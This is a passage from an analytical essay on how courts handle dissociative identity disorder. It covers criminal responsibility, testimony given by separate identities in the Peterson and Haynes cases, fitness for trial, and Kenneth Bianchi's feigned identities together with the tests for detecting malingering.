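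These are good reasons for caution, but exclusion is drastic because it can take away a defendant's only defence. It would have been particularly hard to justify in Denny-Shaffer's case, since the government's own expert accepted the diagnosis and doubted she was pretending. The Tenth Circuit follows the general rule that once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the jury decides whether a diagnosis amounts to legal insanity. Because the defendant must prove insanity, a jury can reject a weak claim after hearing it.

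A court may also consider DID for reasons other than insanity. In the Ohio case of *Nicholas*, a boy told police that "Jeff", who was in his head, had killed a woman. One issue was whether the juvenile system could treat him. Court News Ohio reports that a psychologist diagnosed DID and thought that several years of intensive residential therapy could succeed. The psychologist could not name a study showing that such treatment works for violent adolescents with the disorder. The court therefore had to assess whether treatment was likely to work, and this did not depend on which identity had been in control.

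### Saks's argument for acquittal

Elyn Saks, the legal scholar behind the blood transfusion case, thinks that courts would convict too many people under either the control test or the host test. In *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), she argues that a defendant with DID is responsible only if every identity acquiesced in the crime, meaning that it took part or could have prevented the crime but did not. Under this rule, the man in the jeweller's shop is not guilty, because Abe neither took part nor could have stopped Bob.

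Behnke, who worked with Saks on the book but disagrees with her about this, summarises her objection to the existing tests. Saks argues that if Bob is enough like a person for a court to judge his state of mind, Abe must be too, and that a court that examines only one of them treats the other as though he did not exist. She also objects that an identity other than the host may be just as prominent in the defendant's mental life.

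She supports her rule in three ways, depending on what identities are:

- If identities are separate persons, convicting the defendant punishes innocent people along with the guilty one. Saks cites the principle that ten guilty people should go free rather than one innocent person go to jail.
- If identities are not persons but are centres of consciousness much like persons, they deserve similar protection.
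- If identities are parts of one deeply divided person, important parts of that person had no say in the crime. Saks points out that courts already excuse sleepwalkers and people acting on a hypnotist's suggestion, whose consciousness is also divided.

Saks argues that some identities meet the philosopher Daniel Dennett's six conditions for being a person. A person is rational, has beliefs and intentions, deserves moral consideration, can act morally, uses language and is conscious in a special way, such as being self-conscious. Identities lack separate bodies, but Saks finds it at least plausible that being the same person depends on psychology. John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who exchange minds supports this, since the prince seems to go with his mind.

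If identities are persons, her conclusion is hard to reject. If one conjoined twin stole a watch while the other slept, it would be very hard to justify sending both to prison. This comparison supports her conclusion better than the principle about ten guilty people does, because that principle concerns doubt about who committed a crime, and there is no doubt about Bob.

Sabra Owens recommends the host test as a compromise because it recognises the disorder, gives courts a predictable rule, and lets defendants receive treatment and return safely to the community. Maxwell's second arrest shows that a safe return depends on the treatment, which an acquittal doesn't guarantee.

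### Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke's reply

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke object that Saks needs conditions that distinguish one person from another, but Dennett's only distinguish a person from things like a plant or a chair. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens both met all six conditions, yet they were the same man. An ordinary person on a particular day, or in a particular mood, is also rational and self-conscious and uses language, but nobody concludes that there is a separate person for each day or mood.

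They then propose that a shared body and brain, together with chains of memory that lead back to the same experience, is enough to make two identities the same person. For example, if a boy develops DID sometime after his first day at day care, and each of his identities remembers something from that day, they all remember the experience of one child. Robin and Jennifer Grimsley shared a brain, and both remembered being told about the lump.

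The argument here rests mainly on the shared brain. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke admit that converging memories are difficult to prove, and they often say only that they are likely. An identity may sincerely report no childhood, but memory experiments by Huntjens, Marsh and their colleagues make it more plausible that some shared memories exist even when a patient denies them.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke argue that differences in character between identities don't make a patient with dissociative identity disorder several persons. They give the example of a heroin addict who undergoes a religious conversion. However much he has changed, he can still inherit what his grandfather left him, and a court can still convict him of crimes he committed before the conversion. Otherwise a criminal could escape punishment by changing his personality.

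They give a similar answer to the objection that one identity cannot control another. A person cannot now control what he did yesterday, and he may not remember it, but he still did it. Likewise, Abe's inability to control Bob does not make them two people.

The comparison with a person's past self is less convincing for identities that are aware at the same time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke say it isn't clear why this should matter. It may matter because an identity who watches and objects but cannot intervene looks more like a bystander than a past self. Still, their argument that the identities are one person doesn't depend on the comparison, and a person can also watch himself give in to an addiction, object, and fail to stop.

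They conclude that courts should treat identities as mental states. The jury would then decide whether the defendant met the ordinary standard for insanity when she acted, whatever state she was in. *Responsibility in Cases of Multiple Personality Disorder* (2000), an earlier paper by the same two writers, proposed that the disorder excuses people only if they were insane at the time, typically because of a delusion. This approach will usually lead to the same verdict as the control test, but without treating Bob as a defendant in his own right.

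### Whether division itself can excuse

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke's reply is strongest against the claim that identities are separate persons, which most easily supports Saks's conclusion. It is weaker against her argument that treats the patient as a single divided person. Courts excuse a sleepwalker even though he is the same person asleep as awake. Showing that Abe and Bob are one person therefore removes the worry about punishing an innocent third party, but it does not show that this person deserves blame.

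Whether he does depends partly on how closely DID resembles sleepwalking. Denny-Shaffer's conduct does not look much like sleepwalking. In the months before the abduction, she told her family she was pregnant, obtained altered birth certificates and had herself photographed looking pregnant. At the hospital she invented a convincing reason to be in the nursery. Whichever identities did these things, they adapted to other people and worked towards a goal over several months.

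Someone who acts on a hypnotist's suggestion is a better comparison for Saks, because that person may also act purposefully. But the purpose comes from the hypnotist, whereas Denny-Shaffer's didn't come from anyone else. Besides, in many ordinary crimes, important parts of the person play no role. A man who hits someone in a rage may act against most of what he values, but courts don't acquit him on that ground.

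The case for an excuse would be strongest if the defendant, in the state in which she acted, could not draw on knowledge or values that would normally have stopped her. Saks can explain why this should reduce her blame, while the control test may fail to account for it because it depends only on whether she knew the act was wrong. But this excuse depends on how the disorder affected a particular decision, so it does not support a general rule that one uninvolved identity is enough to acquit.

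Saks's middle position, that identities are centres of consciousness much like persons, is harder to dismiss. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke's argument is about how many persons there are, and one person might still contain two subjects of experience. If Abe has his own point of view, he will experience prison for something he knew nothing about. That would be a reason for a judge to choose treatment or a lighter sentence. It is a weaker reason to acquit the man, because a court can hold that he stole the watch and still consider what prison would be like for him as Abe.

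## Court practice on testimony, sexual consent and fitness for trial

People with DID also come to court as victims and witnesses. The judge then has to decide which identities take the oath and which identities' memories the jury may hear. According to Time's *The 21 Faces of Sarah*, in the few American criminal cases involving the disorder before 1990, the person with DID was the defendant. In 1990, a prosecutor in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, charged a man with sexually assaulting a woman with 21 identities, one of whom had apparently agreed to sex.

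### The prosecution of Mark Peterson

In a park in June 1990, Mark Peterson, a grocery worker, met a 26-year-old woman who called herself Franny. Press reports called her Sarah, the name of her main identity. Neighbours said they had warned him that she had a mental disorder. Two days later he took her to a coffee shop, where Franny told him about Jennifer, a 20-year-old who liked to dance and have fun.

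According to the woman, Peterson asked for Jennifer when they got back to his car, and then asked her, "Can I love you?" She agreed, and they had sex. Partway through, a six-year-old identity called Emily appeared, and Peterson told Jennifer to make sure Emily kept it secret. Sarah remembered nothing of it, but she phoned the police after Franny and Emily told her.

The charge was second-degree sexual assault, which carried up to ten years in prison. The defence argued that Jennifer had consented and that Peterson had not known the woman was ill. District attorney Joseph Paulus told Time that Peterson had called on the identity "that most wanted to have sex", a description that would have helped the defence if the case had depended on consent. But Jennifer said she had taken Peterson's question as an invitation to go dancing, and at the trial she said she had not known what sex was.

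At a one-day pretrial hearing, the court swore in three identities separately. Each time, the woman closed her eyes, paused, and opened them as another identity. The judge gave Sarah a glass of water, and another identity later had no memory of drinking it.

Six identities appeared at the trial that November. In the transcript extracts that Guggenheim selected for an art project, the lawyers mostly asked one identity to fetch the next. Paulus asked Franny for Jennifer so that the defence lawyer, Edward Salzsieder, could question her, and he asked Jennifer for Emily, who wanted her toy bear first. Sarah could testify only that others had told her about the day in the park. Emily said she had "peeked" through the body's eyes. When Salzsieder suggested that Jennifer had not objected to the sex, she said she would tell him whether she had objected once he explained what sex was.

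The jury convicted Peterson on 8 November. He had signed a statement for the police in which he admitted knowing that the woman was mentally ill, and jurors later said that it swayed them, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Mark Peterson*. He testified that he had learned of her illness only after the event, and had signed because he was tired of the interrogation.

The conviction lasted less than six weeks. The neighbour who had testified about warning Peterson turned out to have been in a sexual relationship with the woman for a year. A counsellor alleged that the prosecution had known this and had not told the defence, which Paulus denied. Peterson's lawyer asked the judge to vacate the conviction on this ground, and because the judge had not let a defence psychiatrist examine the woman. The judge vacated it on 18 December, and the prosecution dropped the charge the next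 day. Neither ground concerned the questioning of identities, so the case left no higher-court ruling on whether that method was proper.

### Consent and the Wisconsin statute

The prosecution relied on a law against having sex with someone whose mental illness makes her incapable of appraising her conduct, if the accused knows of her condition. Before the trial, Paulus told the Bangor Daily News (*Victim's multiple personalities complicate rape prosecution*) that he had to prove the illness, the incapacity and Peterson's knowledge, but he did not list lack of consent.

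The offence has changed little since. Under the current statute, published by the Wisconsin Legislature, consent "is not an issue" for it. The Wisconsin Court System's *Second-Degree Sexual Assault* (2026), a model jury instruction, still allows jurors to consider words or actions that suggested consent when deciding whether the complainant could appraise her conduct and whether the accused knew that she could not. Under this instruction, Jennifer's "yes" could not count as permission, but it would be evidence about the woman's condition and about what Peterson knew.

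A jury could therefore convict Peterson without deciding whether one person, one of several, or nobody had consented, and without accepting the diagnosis. Phoenix New Times' *Who Did Ann Roper Stab?* reports that the jurors doubted that the complainant had multiple personality disorder but thought she was mentally ill. A later Wisconsin ruling, *State v. Perkins*, supports that approach. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *§ 940.225(2)(c), Sexual Assault* (2004) reports the court as saying that the jury's task is not to diagnose the complainant and that the prosecution does not always need an expert.

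But the statute does not avoid the problem entirely, because jurors still have to know whose ability to appraise the act matters. This was fairly easy in Peterson's case, since Jennifer seemed not to understand what was happening and Sarah was not aware of it at all. If Jennifer had understood sex as well as any other adult, the prosecution would have had to argue that the woman was incapable because Sarah knew nothing, which resembles the argument that a host's ignorance can excuse a crime. The defence would have argued that Jennifer's understanding was what mattered, because she was in control. The wording of the statute does not settle which side would be right.

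If one absent identity were enough to make a woman incapable of consent, many people with DID could never have a lawful sexual relationship with anyone who knew about their condition. The statute sensibly requires more than a diagnosis: the illness must actually prevent the person from appraising what she is doing. The neighbour's relationship with Sarah was therefore not automatically a crime, but it badly damaged a prosecution that presented her as unable to make that judgment.

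### The testimony of Jeni Haynes

In the Australian case of Jeni Haynes, whether an identity had consented was not in question, because she was a child. Her father, Richard Haynes, raped and abused her in the 1970s and early 1980s, when she was between four and eleven. She says she developed about 2,500 identities to survive it. She reported him to the Australian police in 2009. Us Weekly's *‘We Are Jeni' Recap* reports that she wrote a 90,000-word statement to which all her identities contributed. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that Britain extradited him in 2017.

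At the trial in Sydney in early 2019, the court allowed Jeni Haynes to give evidence as different identities. One was Symphony, a four-year-old who remembered the abuse. According to the BBC, six identities were prepared to testify, while Jezebel's *Victim Allowed to Testify Through the 2,500 Personalities She Invented to Survive* reports that she confronted her father as five.

Haynes's identities did not testify for long. She told the BBC that she took the oath and "a few hours later" got back into her body and walked out. *Forty-five years jail for father who sexually abused daughter* (Connellan, 2019) reports that her father pleaded guilty only after she had begun giving evidence. The prosecution had suggested offering him a deal, and she reluctantly agreed because it would send him to prison. According to the NZ Herald, more than 30 identities helped deliver her 17-page statement in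 May about the harm he had done.

Richard Haynes later tried to withdraw his pleas, but the court refused. In September, Judge Sarah Huggett sentenced him to 45 years for 25 offences, with at least 33 to serve. According to The Canberra Times' *Child abusing father jailed for 33 years*, he could not leave prison before he was 104. The New Daily's *‘Depraved and abhorrent’ who raped daughter, sentenced to 45 years in prison* (2019) reports that Huggett called his daughter "a most compelling witness".

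Sarah's identities had testified in Oshkosh almost thirty years before the Haynes case, although the 7am podcast episode *Meet Jeni and her 2681 alter personalities* describes the Haynes testimony as a world first. The Haynes case is more encouraging for witnesses with DID because the conviction stood. But it is a limited precedent because the guilty pleas meant that no verdict rested on what Symphony or the others said.

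### Oaths and personal knowledge

The general rules of evidence are flexible enough that neither trial needed special rules for multiple identities. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which Wisconsin's rules closely resemble, nearly anyone can be a witness. A witness must swear or affirm that she will tell the truth, in a form meant to impress that duty on her conscience.

One oath should be enough in law, since there is one witness, but swearing in each identity is still useful. Sarah's promise could hardly affect Emily's conscience if Emily was unaware of it. The Oshkosh court took three oaths at the first hearing. Haynes described taking one oath, though Us Weekly reported that all of her identities pledged to tell the truth.

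An identity who presents as a four-year-old may not understand an oath. In New South Wales, where Haynes testified, the Evidence Act lets someone who cannot understand the duty to give truthful evidence testify without an oath, after the judge has explained that it is important to tell the truth. A judge could use this rule for Symphony. It depends on what the witness understands when she testifies, whatever her actual age or the age she claims.

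Witnesses must also have personal knowledge of what they describe, which was the practical reason for calling Jennifer and Emily. Sarah knew about the assault only from what others had told her, and a witness usually cannot prove an event by repeating someone else's account. Emily claimed to have seen the assault. If the court had heard only from Sarah, all of the complainant's evidence would have sounded second-hand.

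### Contradictions and cross-examination after a switch

The identities of a person with DID may give different accounts of the same event. When a witness contradicts herself, the opposing lawyer can confront her with her earlier statement, and normally has to give her a chance to explain it. This rule works for a person with DID only if the court treats all her identities as one witness. If Jennifer and Sarah were two witnesses, Jennifer's words at the first hearing would not be an earlier statement by Sarah, so a lawyer could not use them to show that Sarah had changed her story.

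Even when a court treats the identities as one witness, a contradiction in their testimony does not prove a lie. The psychiatrist Frank Putnam told Time that people with the disorder are no less honest than anyone else but may have trouble remembering some facts. Jurors would have to decide whether Sarah had forgotten something, never knew it or preferred not to say. A lawyer could help them by asking which identity had learned each fact, and how.

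A switch between identities during cross-examination is more serious for an accused person, who has a constitutional right in the United States to question the witnesses against him. Jennifer might describe the assault for the prosecution, and then a different identity, who remembers nothing, might answer the defence's questions. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar loss of memory in *United States v. Owens* (1988). A prison officer with a severe head injury remembered naming his attacker to an investigator, but could no longer remember seeing who had hit him. The court held that the defence had been given its chance to cross-examine, because the officer was in court, under oath and answering questions. The defence could point out his poor memory to the jury.

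That ruling suggests that a switch alone would not make Jennifer's evidence inadmissible. But the officer's memory did not change depending on which side was asking the questions. If Jennifer appeared only for the prosecution's questions, the judge should try to bring her back for the defence's, perhaps after a break, since judges have wide control over how lawyers question witnesses. If that failed, the judge could tell the jury to disregard what she had said. The problem did not arise in this form in Oshkosh, because the woman switched when the lawyers asked her to.

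Switching can also hurt the witness. In Guggenheim's extracts, Salzsieder asks Jennifer whether she had been fishing while she danced in the park, and she replies that she couldn't do both at once. The question is reasonable for one woman who spent an evening in one place, but it could easily confuse an identity who was present for only part of it. Crime Library's *Multiple Personalities* reports that three of a defendant's five identities appeared under cross-examination in the Scheirer trial of 1993. A jury may take such a change as a symptom or an evasion, and it has little except the witness's manner to judge by.

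### Memories shaped by therapy and hypnosis

When Paulus asked Jennifer to name a part of the body, she did, and explained that a doctor and someone called Leslie had taught her the words since the assault. Her new vocabulary does little harm to her testimony, because she said where it came from. It would be much worse if a therapist had also suggested what happened and the witness could no longer tell the suggestion from her own memory.

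American courts have been particularly wary of hypnosis, which can make people more confident about a memory without making it more accurate. Their caution matters for DID because some therapists have used hypnosis to reach identities. California generally lets a hypnotised witness testify only about memories that were recorded before the hypnosis. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not automatically exclude a defendant's own testimony because hypnosis had refreshed her memory, though states can set stricter rules for other witnesses.

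Police, like therapists, can wrongly conclude that someone has multiple personalities. In 1982 officers in Indiana suspected Cathy Burns of shooting her two sons, which she denied. They guessed that she had multiple personalities and questioned her under hypnosis, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Burns v. Reed* (1991). She called both herself and the attacker "Katie", and the officers took this as support for their theory. She spent four months in a psychiatric ward, where doctors concluded that she did not have multiple personalities. A judge excluded what she had said under hypnosis, and the prosecution dropped the charges.

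Ordinary therapy is harder to regulate, because there may be no single session after which a memory becomes suspect. A defence lawyer can ask about the treatment, obtain some of the records and call an expert on suggestion. This happened in a 1991 civil case in California, in which two sisters accused their mother of abusing them in satanic rituals. One sister claimed to have at least ten personalities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman Tells Satanic Horror Story to Jury* (1991). The sisters' expert defended such memories, while sceptics blamed therapists for coaching their patients.

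Courts can also hold the therapist liable afterwards. *Interesting news piece* (Peterson, 1999) reproduces a news agency's report on a Wisconsin jury that awarded a family about $850,000 after finding that a psychiatrist had been negligent in treating a woman who accused him of implanting false memories of abuse. The trial examined hypnosis and the diagnosis of multiple personality disorder. This is a good reason to look for evidence that does not come from the identities, although it does not show that the memories of patients with DID are generally false. In the Haynes case, the father's guilty pleas provided such evidence, but he later tried to withdraw them.

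### Fitness to stand trial

A court cannot fairly try someone who is unable to take part in her own defence. Under the American test, from *Dusky v. United States* (1960), a defendant must have a rational and factual understanding of the proceedings and be able to consult her lawyer with a reasonable degree of understanding. She should know the charge, the roles of the judge and prosecutor, and the consequences of a guilty plea. She should also be able to give her lawyer her account of events and respond to the evidence. The test concerns her state during the trial, so she can be fit even if she was insane at the time of the alleged crime.

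Amnesia for the crime does not usually make a defendant unfit for trial. In *Wilson v. United States* (1968), a man had fractured his skull in a crash while fleeing a robbery and remembered nothing about the robbery. The appeal court told the trial judge to consider, among other things, how well the defence could reconstruct events from other evidence and how strong the prosecution's case was. The website lb-lee summarises an Indiana case, *Darby v. State* (1987), in which a woman convicted of manslaughter argued that she had been unfit because she had lost her memory of the incident before she saw a lawyer. The court affirmed the conviction.

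A defendant who switches between identities during the trial may also forget parts of it. If one identity hears a witness on Monday and another meets the lawyer on Tuesday, she may not be able to tell the lawyer that the witness was lying. Written notes and a short summary each morning could solve much of this, especially since patients in memory experiments recognised some of what they could not recall. Notes and summaries would not help if one identity kept dismissing the lawyer another had hired.

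Some courts have found defendants with the disorder unfit for trial. Colorado courts ruled in 1984 and 1987 that Ross Carlson, accused of murdering his parents, could not stand trial until he had treatment specifically for multiple personality disorder. A psychologist for the defence told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that "the individual is simply not there". Billy Milligan's doctors reported that he was competent once his identities had fused, but Time's *The Man with Ten Personalities* adds that the identities soon separated again.

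To be fit for trial, a defendant must be able to understand the trial and work with her lawyer. Someone with several identities could do both if enough information passed between the identities. If the law required her to be fully integrated first, people like Carlson could wait in hospital for years without anyone deciding whether they were guilty.

A forensic psychiatrist took this approach in a 2020 case report about a 50-year-old woman he called Doris Neely. A young man reading upstairs heard banging, smelled smoke, and found her in his kitchen piling towels and linen on a lit stove. When he grabbed her arm and asked what she was doing, she said, "I'm sick!" She then walked out and drove off in a truck, and he gave its number plate to the police. On the same day, someone set three fires in the basement of a therapist who had stopped treating Neely about six months earlier. Prosecutors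 charged her with burglary and attempted arson at the first house, and burglary and arson at the second.

Neely said she remembered nothing of the first fire and so could not have set it, and she denied setting the second. Her husband told the police that she had been diagnosed with DID 25 years earlier. During the three-year legal process, four forensic psychiatrists examined her and disagreed about whether she had the disorder or was pretending, whether she was fit for trial and whether she had been insane.

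The last of the four evaluators, whom both sides had accepted, assessed Neely at three levels: the particular identities, the way they worked together, and the whole human being. A psychiatrist who judged fitness only at the first level might find one identity who knew nothing about the charges and stop there. Assessing the other levels shows whether the defendant can get that information from another identity and use it. The evaluator concluded that Neely had DID but exaggerated its severity, and that she was fit to stand trial and legally sane.

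His method is better for assessing fitness than counting identities, because a defendant has to keep track of events over days or weeks. But the method relies heavily on the examiner's judgement. Neely's earlier examiners had disagreed with one another, and nobody can directly observe how much one identity tells another.

### Several sources of evidence and one legal person

In all these cases, the courts let identities speak but treated the complainant or defendant as one person. Sarah told the police that Peterson had assaulted two of her identities, Jennifer and Emily, but the prosecution charged him with one assault on one woman. Judge Huggett sentenced Richard Haynes for what he did to one daughter, regardless of how many of her identities described the harm. A fit defendant stands trial once, and any sentence applies to all her identities. Likewise, when Louisiana's highest court suspended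 a lawyer with the disorder in 1978 after his conviction for credit card fraud, none of his identities could practise.

This is consistent, because a witness is useful for what she can report, and she may be able to report things as Emily that she cannot report as Sarah. Rights and penalties depend instead on who will have to live with the result. A court can therefore take Emily's evidence seriously without treating her as a person, just as it can use a diary without asking whether the woman who wrote it at twenty is the same person who now reads it aloud.

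Letting every identity testify works well in criminal trials partly because the complainant does not run the case. If Jennifer had wanted Peterson to go free and Sarah had wanted him in prison, both could have told the court, and Paulus could have gone ahead anyway. In a civil case, such as the one the two sisters brought against their mother, the claimant has to tell her lawyer whether to sue, settle or drop the claim. If her identities disagreed, letting them all testify would not determine whose instructions the lawyer should follow.

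## Feigned and imitated multiple identities

If courts hear from a defendant's identities, or excuse him because of them, some defendants will have a reason to invent them. Feigned multiplicity is the deliberate pretence of having several identities in order to gain something. Kenneth Bianchi's is probably the best-documented case. Police in Bellingham, Washington, arrested Bianchi, a supervisor at a security firm, in January 1979 for murdering two young women. Detectives soon suspected him of the "Hillside Strangler" murders in Los Angeles as well.

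### How "Steve" appeared

Orne, Dinges and Orne (1984), in *On the differential diagnosis of multiple personality in the forensic context*, recount that Bianchi spent the first two months after his arrest inventing alibis. He asked his mother to put on rubber gloves, type an anonymous confession and post it from Seattle, but she told his lawyer instead. He also persuaded a woman friend to say she had been with him. At this stage he did not claim to have forgotten the evening of the murders.

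None of the alibis held up, and Bianchi faced the death penalty. His lawyer read him a psychiatric report from his childhood to suggest that he might have an insanity defence, and arranged for John Watkins, an expert on hypnosis, to see him. On 21 March, after a long hypnotic induction, Watkins said there might be "another part of Ken" and asked it to lift the left hand and speak. A voice said it was not Ken and, when Watkins asked for a name, answered "Steve". Within minutes Steve implicated himself in the Los Angeles murders, and later in the session he described killing the two women in Bellingham. When Ken returned, he asked who Steve was. A week later Bianchi pleaded not guilty by reason of insanity.

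Bianchi had had chances to learn how to imitate someone with multiple identities. He had seen *The Three Faces of Eve*, the film about Chris Sizemore, and his jailer reported that the television in his cell was on when *Sybil* aired, a week before Watkins came. National magazines had covered Billy Milligan's acquittal a few months earlier, although nobody knows whether Bianchi read about it.

### What Bianchi did under each check

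The court asked six experts to examine Bianchi. One of them, the psychiatrist Martin Orne, worked for the prosecution and had spent years comparing hypnotised people with people who pretend to be hypnotised. Since Steve had emerged under hypnosis, Orne wanted to know whether the hypnosis was real. He accepted that if Bianchi had faked the hypnosis, this would not prove that he was also faking Steve, but it would make Bianchi's other claims harder to believe.

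Orne told Bianchi to see his lawyer in an empty chair, and then had him turn towards the real lawyer. Most people pretending to be hypnotised deny seeing the real man, because he can't be in two places. Deeply hypnotised people usually name him calmly, perhaps with some puzzlement. Bianchi acknowledged both lawyers, but he became agitated and repeatedly asked how the man could be in two places. In another session he leaned forward to shake hands with the imaginary lawyer and told Orne, "You must be able to see him". Orne had never known a hypnotised person to do either unprompted, and thought Bianchi was trying to convince him.

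Two other checks of whether Bianchi was really hypnotised were inconclusive. In the first, Orne drew an imaginary circle on Bianchi's hand and suggested that the skin inside it was numb. He told Bianchi to say "yes" when he felt a touch and "no" when he did not. A pretender tends to stay silent when touched inside the circle, since a person who felt nothing would have no reason to answer. Bianchi stayed silent on the one trial that the camera recorded clearly, but he had said "no" once on an earlier trial, so Orne and colleagues gave the result little weight. The second check looked for facts that a person remembers from hypnosis without knowing where he learned them. Only about a third of deeply hypnotised people show this effect, so its absence in Bianchi was not evidence that he was pretending.

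Orne then tested the identities by giving Bianchi hints. Before hypnotising him, Orne remarked that having only two was "pretty rare". Ralph Allison, another of the experts, had already searched for further identities under hypnosis and found none. This time a third, called Billy, announced himself, asked for more time, and appeared in full after dinner. Orne also hinted that Ken would be more believable if he had some faults. Four days later, Ken told a different examiner about thefts and a fraud that he had previously left Steve to talk about.

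Steve had changed too. In March he was fairly polite and sat still, but a month later he was shouting, swearing and chain-smoking. Bianchi, as Ken, repeatedly expressed amazement at objects that Steve had moved or left behind, including a pile of torn-off cigarette filters, although by then he knew all about Steve. Bianchi's mother, partners, friends and colleagues could not recall any sudden changes in his character or unexplained gaps in his memory.

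The police also found a real Steve Walker. In 1978 Bianchi had advertised a job for a psychologist in order to collect applicants' records. He then wrote to the colleges of one applicant, Thomas Steven Walker, signing himself "Steve Walker" and asking for diplomas with the name left blank. Under hypnosis he later said that Steve's surname was "Walker" and that Steve had first appeared when Bianchi was nine.

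Orne concluded that Bianchi was pretending and diagnosed antisocial personality disorder with sexual sadism. Bianchi eventually pleaded guilty to avoid execution. He stopped keeping his diary of psychological insights, which he had known the experts were reading, and began to blame the murders on an acquaintance who had since died.

### How much the checks prove

Orne's test is good evidence that Billy did not exist before the hint, but it does not show that Bianchi made him up knowingly. People with DID are often highly hypnotisable, and experiments had already shown that suggestion under hypnosis can produce something like a new identity, so a sincere but suggestible patient might also have produced Billy.

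The clinicians' suggestions may also explain the changes in Ken and Steve. Watkins had told Ken that he would gradually find out about Steve and grow stronger, and Allison had suggested that the identities would fuse. Orne and colleagues concede that this treatment could explain some of the leakage between the two, though not Billy. Their standard was also strict. They expected stable barriers between identities, but later memory experiments found that information crosses between identities in patients whom nobody suspected of lying, so many of those patients might have failed Orne's test.

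The checks for hypnosis depended on Orne's experience. He knew which side had hired him, and nobody unfamiliar with the case rated the recordings. In one of Orne's earlier studies, the celebrated hypnotist Milton Erickson could not tell pretenders from hypnotised people. Orne replied, fairly, that he himself had learned from feedback about who had been pretending, but he didn't report how often he was wrong.

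Watkins, who still believed in Steve, explained the lack of witnesses by saying that Steve usually disguised himself as Ken. Orne and his co-authors replied that people should at least have noticed Ken's confusion when he came back to a situation he didn't remember. They added that looser criteria make it harder to show that any claim is false. Watkins also thought it would be stupid to fake a disorder that does not in itself count as insanity. But Milligan had just used it to win an acquittal, and the three experts who found that Bianchi had a dissociative disorder all told the court that he was insane.

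The surname is much harder to explain away, because Steve had told Watkins in March that he didn't know it. That makes it hard to argue that Steve wrote the letters about the diplomas and kept the name. The best evidence against Bianchi came from detectives and from people who had known him before he had anything to gain.

### Pretence, mistaken belief and exaggeration

Many people who wrongly claim to have DID are not lying. Pietkiewicz and colleagues assessed 85 people in Poland and studied six women from that group who believed they had DID but, in the researchers' judgement, did not. Therapists or doctors had suggested the diagnosis to four of them, and the other two had reached it by reading. None of the six had amnesia for everyday events. One of them, a playwright called Dominique, said that someone inside her named Greg had "switched on" and argued with a shop cashier over the price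 of batteries. But she remembered the argument and added, "I mean, I did it".

The diagnosis gave these women a way to describe feelings they found unacceptable, and it attracted interest from friends and family. Most were disappointed or angry to lose the diagnosis. One who had lived on disability benefits for 15 years hoped it would explain why she could not work. A 22-year-old called Victoria was relieved, because she no longer had to search for a childhood trauma that she didn't think had happened. It would be unfair to call these women frauds, because they had real problems and some had learned from professionals to describe those problems as DID.

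Pietkiewicz and colleagues list 13 warning signs of imitated DID. These include eagerness to discuss symptoms, clinical jargon, announcing a switch in advance, and blaming another identity for shameful acts while remembering everything neutral or pleasant. They say genuine patients tend to hide the disorder out of fear and shame. The list is useful, but someone who has spent nine years in therapy for DID will also know the jargon. The researchers had not validated their interview, and they judged the women in their study against a theory of separate dissociative parts that memory experiments have called into question.

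A person can also have DID and exaggerate it. The last psychiatrist to examine Doris Neely, the woman accused of setting fires, concluded that this was true of her. Proving that a defendant exaggerated her symptoms therefore does not rule out DID.

According to van Impelen, Merckelbach and colleagues (2017), in *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology*, existing tests can show whether someone's symptoms are credible, but not why a person reports symptoms that are not credible. The reason might be money, a lighter sentence or a wish to be a patient.

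### Interviews and tests for feigning

Clinicians are poor at detecting feigned symptoms unaided. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes an experiment in which six actors feigned post-traumatic stress disorder at a treatment centre. The staff noticed nothing at first. After the researchers warned them that some patients were pretending, they identified half of the actors but also accused 57% of the genuine patients.

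In a structured interview, clinicians ask everyone the same questions. Huntjens and colleagues cite a validation study of the Dutch version of the main interview for dissociative disorders. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, raters' agreement was 0.96 on whether a patient had any dissociative disorder and 0.70 on which one. But two raters can agree and both be fooled. In Marsh and colleagues' second experiment, a researcher who didn't know who was acting gave actors and patients similar ratings for how their amnesia and identities appeared. The researcher rated the actors as less likely to have genuine identities and more likely to be feigning, but both differences only just reached statistical significance.

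Symptom validity tests look for answers that real patients seldom give. The Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS) has 172 items. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, it checks for rare or absurd symptoms, unlikely combinations, and mismatches between what people report and how they behave. The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS) is a questionnaire with 75 true-or-false statements. According to *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*, it catches about 91% of pretenders (its sensitivity) and clears about 65% of honest people (its specificity).

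The SIMS does much worse with DID. *The utility of the structured inventory of malingered symptomatology*, a thesis from Towson University, found that it classified 67.7% of genuine patients as malingering. This is probably because the test counts unusual symptoms as evidence of malingering, and people with DID have many of them. Many patients hear voices, including children's voices, and have physical symptoms without a clear medical cause. One SIMS item is a statement that hints do not help when the person can't remember something. A patient who believes that a memory belongs to another identity could honestly answer "true".

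Other tests do better if examiners interpret them with these patients in mind. Brand, Tursich and Tzall, in *Utility of the SIRS-2 in Distinguishing Genuine From Simulated Dissociative Identity Disorder*, compared 49 patients with 77 well-coached pretenders. The SIRS best balanced recognizing genuine patients with detecting pretenders when they used it with a supplementary score, the Trauma Index. The newer edition, the SIRS-2, rarely misclassified genuine patients but missed more pretenders. On the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire, genuine patients score high on several scales that usually suggest exaggeration. Brand, Chasson and colleagues (2016), in *MMPI-2 Item Endorsements in Dissociative Identity Disorder vs. Simulators*, report that the scale that best distinguishes genuine patients from pretenders is one made up of answers rare even among psychiatric patients.

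These studies are all limited because the researchers told volunteers to pretend, and a volunteer has much less to lose than a defendant facing execution and much less time to prepare. Coons and Milstein avoided this problem in *Factitious or malingered multiple personality disorder* by comparing 11 real cases of pretence with 50 patients. The groups differed little in their symptoms or the character of their identities. Neither brain-wave recordings nor the MMPI helped distinguish them, but interviews with people who knew them did, as in Bianchi's case.

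### The base-rate problem

Even a good test can mislead if few of the people who take it have the condition. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people claim to have DID and take a test that is right 90% of the time, both for people who have the disorder and for people who don't.

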